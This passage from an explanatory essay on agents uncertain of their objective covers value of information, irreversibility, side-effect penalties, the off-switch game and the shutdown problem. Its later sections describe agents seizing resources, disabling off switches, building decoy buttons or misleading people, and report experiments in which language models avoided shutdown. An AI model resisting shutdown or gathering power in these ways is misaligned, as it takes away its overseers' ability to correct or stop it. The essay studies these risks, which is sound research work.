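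where $o$ includes the next state $s'$, and $b'$ is the result of updating $b$ on $o$. The first term is the immediate reward, averaged over the candidates. The second is the value of what comes later. An action that reveals something about the objective can raise the second term, for the reason given in Good's theorem.

An action can therefore be worth taking just for what it reveals. Suppose walking to the shed lowers the reward by 0.5 under either objective, and what the machine sees there is as informative as the 80% hint. Ignoring discounting, the walk is worth 5.32 − 0.5 = 4.82, so the machine should go. A machine certain of the average objective would thin the trees whatever it found, so the walk is worth only 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 to it. It stays where it is, and the two machines now differ in their first action.

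Because this is a POMDP, planning can take a great deal of computation. A shortcut is to have the machine update its probabilities after each observation and always act on the current average, without planning for what it might learn. The machine then makes good use of any hint it happens to receive, but it never walks to the shed to look for one.

Another shortcut is to give the agent a bonus for variety. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) tests one such method on a small example with an unknown bit. An action called READ takes the agent to a state that reveals the bit. NOISE takes it to one of two states at random and reveals nothing. The method rewards the agent for unpredictability in its own actions and in where they lead. Since READ has a predictable result for either value of the bit and NOISE doesn't, the best policy under this objective picks NOISE two-thirds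 of the time. In the garden, a machine with such a bonus might spend its time watching leaves blow around.

### Rewards the agent sees

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees a reward after each action, and that reward is evidence about the objective. The simplest case is the bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more.

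Suppose the gardening machine has two identical rows of trees and sees its score for the first before starting the second. Thinning scores 3 under either objective, so it doesn't reveal which objective is correct. Cutting does, because it scores 10 under one and −10 under the other. If the machine cuts the first row, its expected score is 2 for that row and, now that it knows the objective, 7.6 for the second, for a total of 9.6. Leaving the first row alone also reveals the objective and gives an expected total of 9.2. Thinning both rows gives 6. The machine should therefore start by cutting, even though thinning has a higher expected score for the first row and would be the best choice if there were only one row.

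Real scores are usually noisy, so the agent may have to try an action several times. Exploring is still worthwhile if the agent will have enough later decisions in which to use what it learns.

### Rewards the agent sees only sometimes

In many real tasks, nobody scores every action. Parisi and colleagues introduced the monitored Markov decision process in 2024 to describe such tasks. It adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees its reward. The monitor might be a supervisor who goes home in the evening, or a sensor the agent has to switch on. A reward counts toward the total even if the agent doesn't see it.

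In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) trained a simulated robot to look after eight plants on a 10-by-10 grid. It scored 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It saw these scores only if it asked for monitoring, which carried a penalty of 0.2 per step. Under the best policy, the robot never asks, because once it can water plants correctly it gains nothing from being monitored. But it has to ask during training to learn that policy.

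They compared three ways of handling the rewards the robot didn't see. The best was to train a model on the visible rewards and use it to predict the rest. Ignoring steps with unseen rewards did worse, and so did counting those rewards as zero. If unseen rewards count as zero, watering a dry plant seems to be worth 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it, so the robot has a reason to keep paying for monitoring after it has nothing left to learn.

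The reward model also let robots do well in places where they could never see a reward, by generalizing from places where they could. Sometimes it generalized wrongly and produced bad behavior, so a designer who relies on this generalization has to check whether the unmonitored cases resemble the monitored ones.

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, proved the first bound on how long an agent needs to learn when it cannot always see its rewards. The bound limits the number of steps at which their algorithm falls noticeably short of its target policy, and it grows in proportion to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If that chance falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the bound becomes about ten times larger. They also showed, in a simpler bandit problem, that essentially no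 algorithm can avoid this dependence.

Their algorithm alternates between two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes, the agent tries to see rewards it has never seen. In "optimize" episodes, it tries to score well and assumes that any reward it has never seen is as low as possible. The algorithm needs both because an agent that was always optimistic about unseen rewards would forever pursue ones it could never see, while an agent that was always pessimistic might never look at the ones it could. On 48 benchmarks, the algorithm beat the previous best method on 43 and matched it on the other five. In one of the tasks, telling the agent in advance how the monitor worked cut the steps it needed by 30% on average.

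The pessimism gives a worst-case guarantee. An agent that maximizes expected value would instead use the average value for any reward it can never see.

### Paying for answers

The simplest kind of question has a fixed penalty and gets an immediate answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) describes a way to include observations that carry a penalty in an ordinary planning problem. We replace each action with two versions, one with the observation and one without, and subtract the penalty from the reward of the first. The gardening machine would then choose between, for example, "thin" and "thin and ask".

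The 80% hint is worth 2.32 to the machine if it has one row of trees, and 23.2 if it has ten identical rows to deal with at once, because it can use the same answer for every row. An agent with a lot of similar work ahead should therefore be willing to give up more for an answer than one that is nearly done.

Some observations damage what the agent is trying to achieve. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy imagines an agent that wants to make paperclips inside a closed box. It works the machinery with levers on the outside and can open a shutter to look inside, but opening the shutter makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The agent should look occasionally while it is learning to use the levers, then keep the shutter closed most of the time. Good's theorem doesn't apply directly because looking causes damage, so the agent has to subtract the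 expected damage from the value of what it would see.

An agent that can keep asking also has to decide when to stop. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) studies an agent that can delay committing to a final reward to learn more about it, but incurs running costs while it waits. To bound the value of another observation, the paper assumes that the agent could collect whichever reward looks better immediately afterwards, at no further cost. It then uses this bound to work out how many observations the planner needs to consider.

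Several answers together can be worth buying even when the next answer alone is worth less than it costs. Suppose the machine can buy up to two independent 55% hints for 0.05 each. One hint is worth nothing, so a machine that looks only one question ahead never asks. But if both hints are "timber", $p$ rises to 0.69 and the machine should cut, which makes the pair worth about 0.22. If the machine buys the second hint only when the first is "timber", it pays about 0.08 on average, for a net gain of roughly 0.14.

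## Irreversible actions and information that arrives later

An agent that will learn its objective tomorrow can act on the average objective today and change course once it learns. That plan goes wrong only if today's action is irreversible, meaning it removes options the agent would otherwise have later. Irreversibility therefore gives an uncertain agent a reason to hold back only if the agent expects to learn something.

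### The trees over two days

Suppose the owner is away for two days and wants either timber (probability 0.6) or the trees kept (0.4). Each day the machine receives a value that depends on the trees' condition and the owner's objective. Cut trees are worth 10 if the owner wants timber and −10 if the owner wants them kept. Thinned trees are worth 3 in both cases, and untouched trees are worth 0 if the owner wants timber and 4 if the owner wants them kept. The machine doesn't see these values, so it can't learn from them, but the owner may phone overnight to state the objective.

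In one version of the garden, the machine can undo its cutting and thinning overnight. In the other, whatever it cuts or thins on the first day stays that way for the second. (Nobody can uncut a tree, but the comparison needs both cases.) These are the expected totals for the two days if the machine makes the best available choice on the second:

| Can the machine undo its work? | Does the owner phone? | Cut first | Thin first | Leave first | Best first action |
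|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 5 | 6 | 4.6 | Thin |
| Yes | Yes | 9.6 | 10.6 | 9.2 | Thin |
| No | No | 4 | 6 | 4.6 | Thin |
| No | Yes | 4 | 6 | 9.2 | Leave |

In the last row, leaving the trees is worth 1.6 on the first day. On the second day the machine can do what the owner wants, which is worth the usual average of 7.6. Thinning gives 3 on both days, and cutting gives 2.

In the second row, the machine can expect 7.6 on the second day whatever it did on the first, so it should take the action with the highest average value for the first day alone. Its uncertainty still changes its policy, because it will respond to the call, but does not change its first action.

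If the owner phones with probability $r$ rather than for certain, leaving the trees is worth $4.6+4.6r$, which is more than 6 when $r$ is above about 30%.

It also matters which options an action removes. Suppose the machine can't restore thinned trees but can still cut them down. Thinning first is then worth 3 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 10.2, which beats leaving them. The machine loses only the chance to get 4 instead of 3 from an owner who wants the trees kept, and it gains more than that on the first day. An uncertain agent therefore shouldn't automatically pick the action that changes least.

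### Option value

In 1974, the economists Arrow and Fisher (in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and Claude Henry showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to develop a site permanently. The OECD likewise says in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that uncertainty and irreversibility require a different decision rule only if there is also an opportunity to learn.

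Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version. A planner can develop a tract of land now, later or never, and will find out at the start of the second period what each use is worth. Let $B_2(d,\theta)$ be the second-period benefit, where $d$ is 1 if the land is developed by then and 0 if it isn't. A planner who preserves the land now can expect $\mathbb{E}[\max_d B_2(d,\theta)]$ from the second period. One who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages will count only $\max_d\mathbb{E}[B_2(d,\theta)]$. (Fisher admits to having done this himself, along with generations of cost-benefit analysts.) The difference is the option value:

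$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_d B_2(d,\theta)\right]-\max_d\mathbb{E}\left[B_2(d,\theta)\right]\;\ge\;0$$

The option value is never negative, for the same reason that free information never has negative value in Good's theorem. Both planners put the same value on developing now, so the option value equals the amount by which the prospect of learning shifts the comparison toward preserving. In the garden it is 4.6, the same as the value of reward information, because leaving the trees is 1.4 worse than thinning them without the phone call and 3.2 better with it. If leaving had been more than 4.6 worse without the call, the machine should have thinned the trees even if it expected the call.

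The term has a second meaning in investment theory, where Dixit and Pindyck use it for the value of being able to postpone an investment. Fisher argued that the two meanings are equivalent, but *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* found flaws in the proof. It splits the Dixit-Pindyck value into the value of the new information and the value of postponing regardless of uncertainty. For the garden, these are 4.6 and −1.4, for a total of 3.2. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, likewise describes the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry value as the value of learning if the planner preserves the site, and the Dixit-Pindyck value as the net value of preserving it. Someone who has already counted the loss from waiting should therefore add 4.6, but shouldn't subtract that loss from the 3.2, which already includes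 it.

The best action today may stay the same even when an agent is uncertain about its objective, can't undo its actions and will learn more later. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, model a society using up a fixed stock of a resource such as oil. At some unknown date, the value of consuming it will be multiplied by a factor that could be above or below 1. They prove that if the factor averages 1, society should consume as it would if preferences were never going to change.

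This is because later generations will spread whatever is left across time in the same way whether they value it more or less, so keeping options open until the news arrives has no benefit. But for a forest that people also value while it stands, the best amount to preserve can be larger than under certainty, smaller, or the same. It tends to be smaller when preferences are unlikely to increase.

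### When better information favors less flexibility

The garden and Fisher's tract of land offer a few distinct actions. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, shows that in such problems, when one action settles all later choices and another leaves them all open, the prospect of better information can never favor the irreversible action. Better information can only raise the value of waiting, and it doesn't change the value of the irreversible action.

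Things are less simple when the agent chooses an amount. Let $x$ be the amount chosen today, and let $J(x,b)$ be the best expected value available tomorrow if the agent's probabilities are then $b$. Epstein's theorem concerns the slope of $J$ with respect to $x$, evaluated at the amount that is best with the better information:

- If the slope is a convex function of $b$, better information raises the best $x$ or leaves it unchanged.
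- If it is concave, better information lowers the best $x$ or leaves it unchanged.
- If it is neither, better information can move $x$ in either direction, depending on the probabilities.

This works because better information spreads out the probabilities the agent might hold tomorrow, which raises the average of a convex function of those probabilities and lowers the average of a concave one. Epstein applies this to a planner who can pave farmland but never restore it. If $x$ is the farmland left, the slope is convex, so a planner who expects better information paves less.

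The prospect of better information can also lead a person to save less. Suppose they divide their wealth between three periods and cannot undo what they consume in the first. They may learn something about the return on their savings before making the second decision. This gives them a reason to save more, so that they can use the information, but it also improves their prospects, which is a reason to consume more now. In Epstein's model, the outcome depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Better information increases saving if this number is below 1, has no effect if it is exactly 1, and reduces saving if it is above 1.

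For example, suppose savings keep their value until the second period and are then equally likely to quadruple or to shrink to a quarter. Without discounting, someone with a risk aversion of 0.5 should save 71.9% of their wealth in the first period if they will learn nothing, and 73.8% if they will learn the return in advance. With a risk aversion of 2, they should save 71.1% if they will learn nothing and 70.3% if they will learn the return. Expecting to learn the return therefore lowers saving instead of raising it, though both effects are small in this example. A machine rationing a tank of water over a dry summer faces a similar problem.

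Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the usual intuition. They note that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that learning favors the less flexible choice. They consider the real exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds a more convenient test, under which the intuition holds if information is worth more to an agent that has kept more flexibility. In the savings example with a risk aversion of 2, information is worth less to someone who has saved more, so the test isn't met. In the garden, the phone call is worth 4.6 if the trees are standing and nothing if the machine has already made a final cut.

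### An objective revealed after a delay

An AI system is in a similar situation when its designer gives it a rough objective now and corrects it later. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli call this a delayed specification assistance game. At some random time $t$ the human reveals the whole reward function. The agent can't affect when this happens and learns nothing about the objective before then. They compare the agent to an empty restaurant, which should prepare for many possible orders until a customer arrives and picks one.

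Once the agent knows the objective, it should follow the best policy for it. The open question is what to do before. Let $V^*_\theta(s)$ be the highest value the agent can get from state $s$ when it knows that $\theta$ is right. A policy followed until the human speaks is then worth

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i\bar R(s_i)+\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[V^*_\theta(s_t)\right]\right]$$

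The first part follows from the averaging result, because the agent makes no informative observations before time $t$. The second part is how well the agent could do from its current state, averaged over the candidate objectives. Turner and his co-authors call a rescaled version of this quantity POWER. For the two-day garden, the formula gives the table's last row: 1.6 + 7.6 for leaving, 3 + 3 for thinning and 2 + 2 for cutting.

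When POWER is the same in every state, as in the garden where the machine can undo its work, the best choice depends only on the average objective. It depends only on POWER when the average reward is the same in every state. As the expected delay grows without limit, the agent can do no better than maximize the average objective.

Planning is easier if the human has the same chance $p$ of speaking at every step. The best policy before the reveal is then the solution of an ordinary MDP with discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$ and reward

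$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[V^*_\theta(s)\right]$$

So the designer doesn't need to solve a POMDP, although computing the second term means solving for the best policy under each candidate objective.

A patient agent should wait even when the daily chance of an answer is small. Suppose the trees have the same daily values forever, the machine can't undo its work, and $\gamma$ is 0.99 per day. Leaving the trees is better than thinning them if the owner has more than about a 0.3% chance of phoning each day, which means an average wait of up to about 325 days. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the chance has to be above about 3.4%.

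### Avoiding side effects

A robot rewarded only for crossing a room may knock over and smash furniture on its way. The designer could penalize each kind of damage separately, but would have to think of them all. The delayed specification game suggests a more general reason to be careful. Smashed furniture makes many possible objectives harder to achieve, and the designer may later reveal one of them.

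Turner and colleagues used the game to evaluate an existing method, attainable utility preservation (AUP). AUP takes a set of auxiliary reward functions, often random ones, and works out how much each action would change the agent's ability to maximize them, compared with doing nothing. It then subtracts from the action's reward a penalty proportional to the average size of the change.

They tested AUP in two small grid worlds. In "Options", an agent taking the quickest route to the goal pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner. In "Damage", an agent taking the quickest route runs into a pacing human. They revealed the true objective at step 10 and scored each agent on how well it had done by then plus how well it could still do. The table shows AUP's score minus the score of an ordinary agent trained only to reach the goal.

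| Objective revealed at step 10 | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random objectives: AUP scored higher | 78% of cases | 49% of cases |
| 1,000 random objectives: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random objectives: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal, with a penalty for the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that objective | −2 | −20 |

The two large numbers are less impressive than they look, because AUP's designers built it to pass these tests and because a penalty of 2 at every step forever adds up to 500 at the discount factor used, 0.996. The last row is more informative, since it shows that the AUP agent gave up little even when the designer turned out to want the reverse. But on random objectives in "Damage", it did no better than the ordinary agent about half the time, and Turner and colleagues were unsure why. They also hadn't derived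 AUP as a solution to the game.

Turner's thesis reports that AUP also avoided side effects in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced AUP's measure of ability with arbitrary scoring functions and its fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts during use, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

Other recent work studies how an agent can learn when some mistakes are permanent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that there is little theory on this, perhaps because it is unclear how an agent should learn about a new action without trying it. Its agent asks for help instead, and the guarantees hold however bad the worst action is. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent can achieve high reward by asking for help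 while becoming self-sufficient, if what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers an agent with nobody to ask. The agent can either do nothing, for a reward of 0, or follow a policy whose reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit. His algorithm experiments only when it can guarantee that a mistake wouldn't be catastrophic. This caution is about the worst case, so it doesn't follow from averaging over objectives.

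### Keeping options open by gathering resources

An agent can also raise its POWER by acquiring resources. Turner proves in his thesis that in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power by keeping options open and staying active. If money, tools and influence help with most objectives, an agent waiting to learn which objective is right has a reason to collect them, and might then be less cautious than an agent that is certain of its objective.

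This can happen in the garden. Suppose the machine can take a neighbor's truck on the first day and leave the trees standing. Taking the truck is worth −1 that day under either objective, but it raises the value of cutting the trees on the second day from 10 to 16 for an owner who wants timber. A machine certain of the average objective would expect −1 + 5.6 = 4.6 from taking the truck and 6 from thinning, so it thins. If the owner will phone overnight and the machine can't undo its work, the uncertain machine would expect −1 + 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 10.2 from taking the truck and 9.2 from leaving the trees, so it should take the truck, which is worthwhile only because of its uncertainty.

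One reply is that the owner presumably cares about the neighbor, and a good set of candidate objectives would reflect that. In this example, an extra penalty of more than 1 under both candidates would stop the machine, as would a penalty of more than 2.5 under only the candidate where the owner wants the trees kept. But someone has to include the penalty, and the delayed specification game was appealing because the designer wouldn't have to list every kind of harm. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities over objectives are hard to specify.

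AUP is another reply, since it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses and would therefore penalize the machine for the truck. But this protection comes from the penalty the designer chose. When Turner and colleagues rewrite the game's solution in a similar form, the result penalizes losses and rewards gains. Their experiments don't establish how much this difference matters, because agents behaved identically when the researchers replaced AUP's penalty with one that punished gains and rewarded losses.

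A third reply is that an agent waiting for information has a reason to stay where people can reach it. If driving off in the truck reduced the chance of receiving the owner's call from certainty to below about 82%, the machine should stay at home. This answers part of a warning in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, that an agent might wander too far away for people to correct it. The paper also warns that an agent might prevent people from correcting it, but the game can't test that because the agent can't block the call and the owner can't take back the truck.

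## A human who can approve or stop the action

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, lets the agent block a correction, unlike the delayed specification game. A person can press a switch to turn a robot off, but the robot can disable the switch first.

### The game

The robot has one action in mind and moves first. It has three options:

- **Act.** It takes the action without giving the person a chance to stop it, for example by disabling the switch.
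- **Switch off.** It turns itself off.
- **Wait.** It proposes the action, and the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Let $U$ be the value of the action to the person, where switching the robot off has value zero. The robot tries to make the outcome as good as possible for her, but it has only a probability distribution over $U$. She can't write down her objective, though she can tell whether this particular action is good. This is therefore a small assistance game in which each player makes one decision.

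### Why waiting is never worse

Suppose the person approves the action when $U\ge 0$ and presses the switch when $U<0$. Acting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$$

For any value of $U$, $\max(U,0)$ is at least $U$ and at least 0. The same holds on average, so waiting is worth at least as much as either acting or switching off. This is the first part of the paper's Theorem 1.

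The second part covers when waiting is strictly better. Waiting beats acting by the expected loss that the person prevents, which is positive if the action might be bad. It beats switching off by the expected gain from the cases she approves, which is positive if the action might be good. If both are possible, waiting is the only best option, and its lead over the next best one is

$$\Delta=\min\left\{\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)],\;\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\right\}$$

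Russell illustrates this with a version of Rob's hotel decision in which the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice says yes 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no, and the value is zero. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because asking avoids a 40% chance of a bad booking with an average loss of 20 (0.4 × 20 = 8).

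The theorem holds however confident the robot is, but the incentive can become very small. In Neth's version, where values range from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reaches Rob correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the same pattern for normally distributed beliefs. If the mean is 10, the incentive to wait is about 4.0 with a standard deviation of 20 and about 0.8 with a standard deviation of 10. If the mean is 30 and the standard deviation is 20, the incentive is about 0.6.

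The result resembles Good's theorem because Alice's answer is a free observation, but Rob gives Alice the final choice, which the agent in Good's theorem keeps. This makes no difference as long as Alice's answers are reliable, because after a "no" the booking is worth −20 on average and Rob would cancel it anyway. Rob might choose differently from Alice if she makes mistakes or if he knows facts that she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, adds such private facts to the model.

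A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by asking first. If Rob were sure that the hotel was worth 10 to Alice and that she would say yes, asking and booking would both be worth 10. If he thought she might refuse by mistake, he would book without asking.

### Choosing what to propose

The owner of the trees can now answer messages. The owner wants timber with probability 0.6 and wants the trees kept with probability 0.4. The machine can propose one job, and it leaves the trees alone if the owner refuses.

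| Job | Do it without asking | Propose it and wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | 2 | 7.6 |
| Thin | 3 | 3.4 |

Asking is better for both jobs, as the theorem requires. (Leaving the trees isn't worth zero here, so $U$ is the value of the job minus the value of leaving them.) But the machine should propose cutting, even though thinning is the better job to do unasked. An owner who wants timber will approve cutting, for a value of 10, and one who wants the trees kept will refuse, for a value of 4, so the owner gets the best outcome in both cases. If the machine proposes thinning, an owner who wants timber will accept it as better than nothing, and the machine will never learn that cutting would have been worth 10.

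If a designer adds an approval step to an existing planner, but the planner still picks the best action under the average objective before asking for permission, it proposes thinning and gets 3.4. To get 7.6, it has to account for the approval step when choosing what to propose. It also has to rely more on the owner's answer, since approving a cut by mistake is much worse than approving thinning by mistake.

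### Why the answer has to carry information

Uncertainty alone doesn't give the robot a reason to wait. Suppose Alice approves with a fixed probability $p$ that has nothing to do with whether she would like the hotel. Waiting is then worth

$$p\,\mathbb{E}[U]+(1-p)\cdot 0$$

This is a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If Alice approves 60% of the time at random, Rob is just as uncertain as before and she says no just as often, but asking is worth 6. Booking the hotel without asking is worth 10, so Rob should do that.

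For any pattern of answers, we can split the value of waiting into two parts:

$$\Pr(\text{approve})\,\mathbb{E}[U]+\operatorname{Cov}(\text{approve},U)$$

The covariance measures how strongly approval is associated with the action's value, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. In Russell's example, Alice approves 60% of the time. If her refusals were random, asking her would be worth 6, compared with 10 for booking without asking. The covariance is 12, which raises the value of asking to 18. At the same approval rate, asking beats booking only when the covariance is above 4.

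A robot that models its off switch as unrelated to its objective, like a lightning strike, will try to protect itself from both. Unless its model makes the person's decision depend on the objective, the averaging result applies to its choice between acting and waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this approach with earlier work by Soares and colleagues, who tried to adjust a known utility function so that an agent would accept shutdown. At best, that adjustment made the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

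The robot also has to learn something from the person's decision that it can't find out elsewhere. In the game, the switch is the only source of information about the objective, and the paper warns that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. If the gardening machine could find out exactly what the owner wants by looking in the shed, it would get 7.6 without asking, and the owner's power to refuse would add nothing to that.

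### The price of too much uncertainty

Since $\Delta$ tends to grow with uncertainty, a designer might be tempted to make a robot less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a modified game where a designer builds a robot for an unknown customer, and the robot gets a noisy observation of what the customer wants. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to overestimate the noise in that observation.

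The robot's incentive to wait rose with its uncertainty, but the robot delivered the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. In tests with one, four and eight available actions, securing a given incentive to wait led to a larger loss of value when the robot had more actions to choose from.

A simplified case shows why the number of options matters. Suppose the owner wants exactly one of several jobs done, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The right job is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −10, and a machine can propose only one. A neighbor names the right job 80% of the time. One machine treats this hint as 80% reliable, and another ignores it and proposes a job at random.

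| Number of jobs | Machine | Incentive to wait | Value delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Uses the hint | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | Ignores the hint | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | Uses the hint | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | Ignores the hint | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With two jobs, ignoring the hint raises the incentive to wait by 3 and lowers the value delivered by 3. With four jobs, it raises the incentive by only 0.5 and lowers the value by 5.5. The owner can stop the machine from doing the wrong job but can't get the right one done by refusing. A designer should therefore give the agent the uncertainty that the evidence supports, and look for another safeguard if that uncertainty doesn't make the agent defer.

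### Thornley's theorem

A different line of work starts from an agent's preferences and predicts what it will do about its off switch. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. The agent's choice changes only the probability of a press, not what happens after a press or without one.

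He proves that if the agent prefers staying on to shutting down, it will try to prevent the button press, and if it prefers shutting down, it will try to cause the press. For example, suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent one and 90% if it tries to cause one. If staying on is worth 5 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4, trying to prevent a press has an expected value of 4.9, compared with 4.5 for doing nothing and 4.1 for trying to cause one. Even a slight preference is enough, because interfering does not itself reduce the agent's payoff.

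The theorem doesn't require the agent to maximize expected value. It needs six weaker conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a correspondingly lower chance of B.
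- It doesn't mind how probability is divided among prospects between which it is indifferent.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.

The last condition and the one about dividing probability let Thornley treat "on" and "off" each as a single prospect, whichever choice led to it. The agent then has three lotteries over these two prospects, and it picks the one most likely to yield the prospect it prefers.

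The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference between staying on and shutting down, but Thornley argues that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. His example is an agent that discovers facts. It can find between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and it always prefers more facts in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can compare every pair and its preferences are transitive, it can be indifferent in at most six of them. For instance, if it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it must prefer three facts in a long run to three in a short one.

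A patient agent may interfere even though doing so usually takes time and resources. If the fact-finder would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101.

Training the agent to dislike interfering would violate the last of the six conditions, but Thornley doubts that such training would be reliable. An agent that learns in training not to block the button might still build a decoy button, mislead people about its plans or get another agent to block the button. Even a general aversion to interfering might be too weak when the agent has an unusually large amount to gain.

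### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a request to shut down is evidence that staying on could lead to something very bad. He adds an earlier step to Thornley's model, in which a person may ask the agent to stop. An agent that had preferred to stay on may prefer to shut down after receiving the request.

This is compatible with Thornley's theorem. After Alice says no, the hotel is worth −20 on average and shutting down is worth 0, so by the theorem Rob should help her press the button. Thornley would count it as a failure if Rob went further and tried to cause the press, because he wants agents that neither prevent nor cause one. Thorstad drops the requirement not to cause a press, since he sees nothing necessarily wrong with an agent that encourages its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

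The case is harder if Rob can disable the switch before Alice has said anything. If he leaves it working and Alice doesn't press it, the booking is worth 30 on average. If he disables it, the booking goes ahead whether or not she would like it, and he expects it to be worth only 10. So in the off-switch game, disabling the switch changes how good "on" is likely to be as well as how likely "on" is, which Thornley's setting rules out.

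Thornley's result assumes that the agent learns nothing new from the button about which outcome is better. This is a natural assumption for the fact-finder, which may learn from a request to stop that someone is about to press the button, but not that staying on would yield fewer facts. Thorstad's reply assumes that human judgment is evidence about the agent's objective and that the agent considers the request credible. An assistance game includes both conditions by design, but an agent produced by ordinary training might meet neither.

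Thorstad argues that anyone who expects a catastrophe has to show that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. Thornley's evidence that it is hard to build agents that *always* do what people want doesn't show this, because an agent could fall well short of that and still stop when warned. This is a fair limit on what the theorem proves about catastrophe, but it gives a designer no positive reason to think that a particular agent will treat a request as evidence.

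In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When instructed to allow the shutdown, the two OpenAI models avoided it 2% of the time or less, but Grok 4 still avoided it 72% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening, eliminated the resistance in three leading models. This fits Thorstad's view that the reasons behind a request matter, but models that only follow clear instructions would behave the same way.

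He also has a reply that doesn't depend on evidence. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying a request and thwarting it, so it breaks Thornley's last condition. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem as an assistance game along similar lines. The person's message covers which actions she prefers and whether she wants the robot off, and the robot's payoff depends on satisfying her preferences. Shutdown can then affect the robot's payoff because she wants it, even if her request reveals nothing about the proposed action.

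Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In small grid worlds, Cullen and colleagues trained such agents to choose at random between run lengths while collecting as many coins as possible within each. Thorstad objects that such an agent would keep choosing at random however many more coins a longer run offered. If a request would have been enough to stop the agent, the designer has given up those extra coins without gaining anything.

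A designer can calculate how strong the evidence from a request to stop must be before a particular agent should comply. Suppose the gardening machine is about to cut the trees when the owner tells it to stop, and it can only carry on or leave them. Cutting is better if the probability of "timber" is above about 58%. If the machine put that probability at 60% before the message, it should stop if an owner who wants the trees kept is at least 1.07 times as likely to send the message as one who wants timber. If it started at 90%, the ratio would have to be at least about 6.4.

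## When the human errs, is costly to ask or knows less than the agent

So far, we have assumed that Alice approves the hotel exactly when she would like it. A real person sometimes answers wrongly, needs time to answer, or doesn't know something the agent knows. Any of these can make it better for the agent to act without asking, even when it is very uncertain about its objective.

### How much noise the incentive to wait can survive

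Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a "noisily rational" human, who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. She lets an action worth $U$ go ahead with probability

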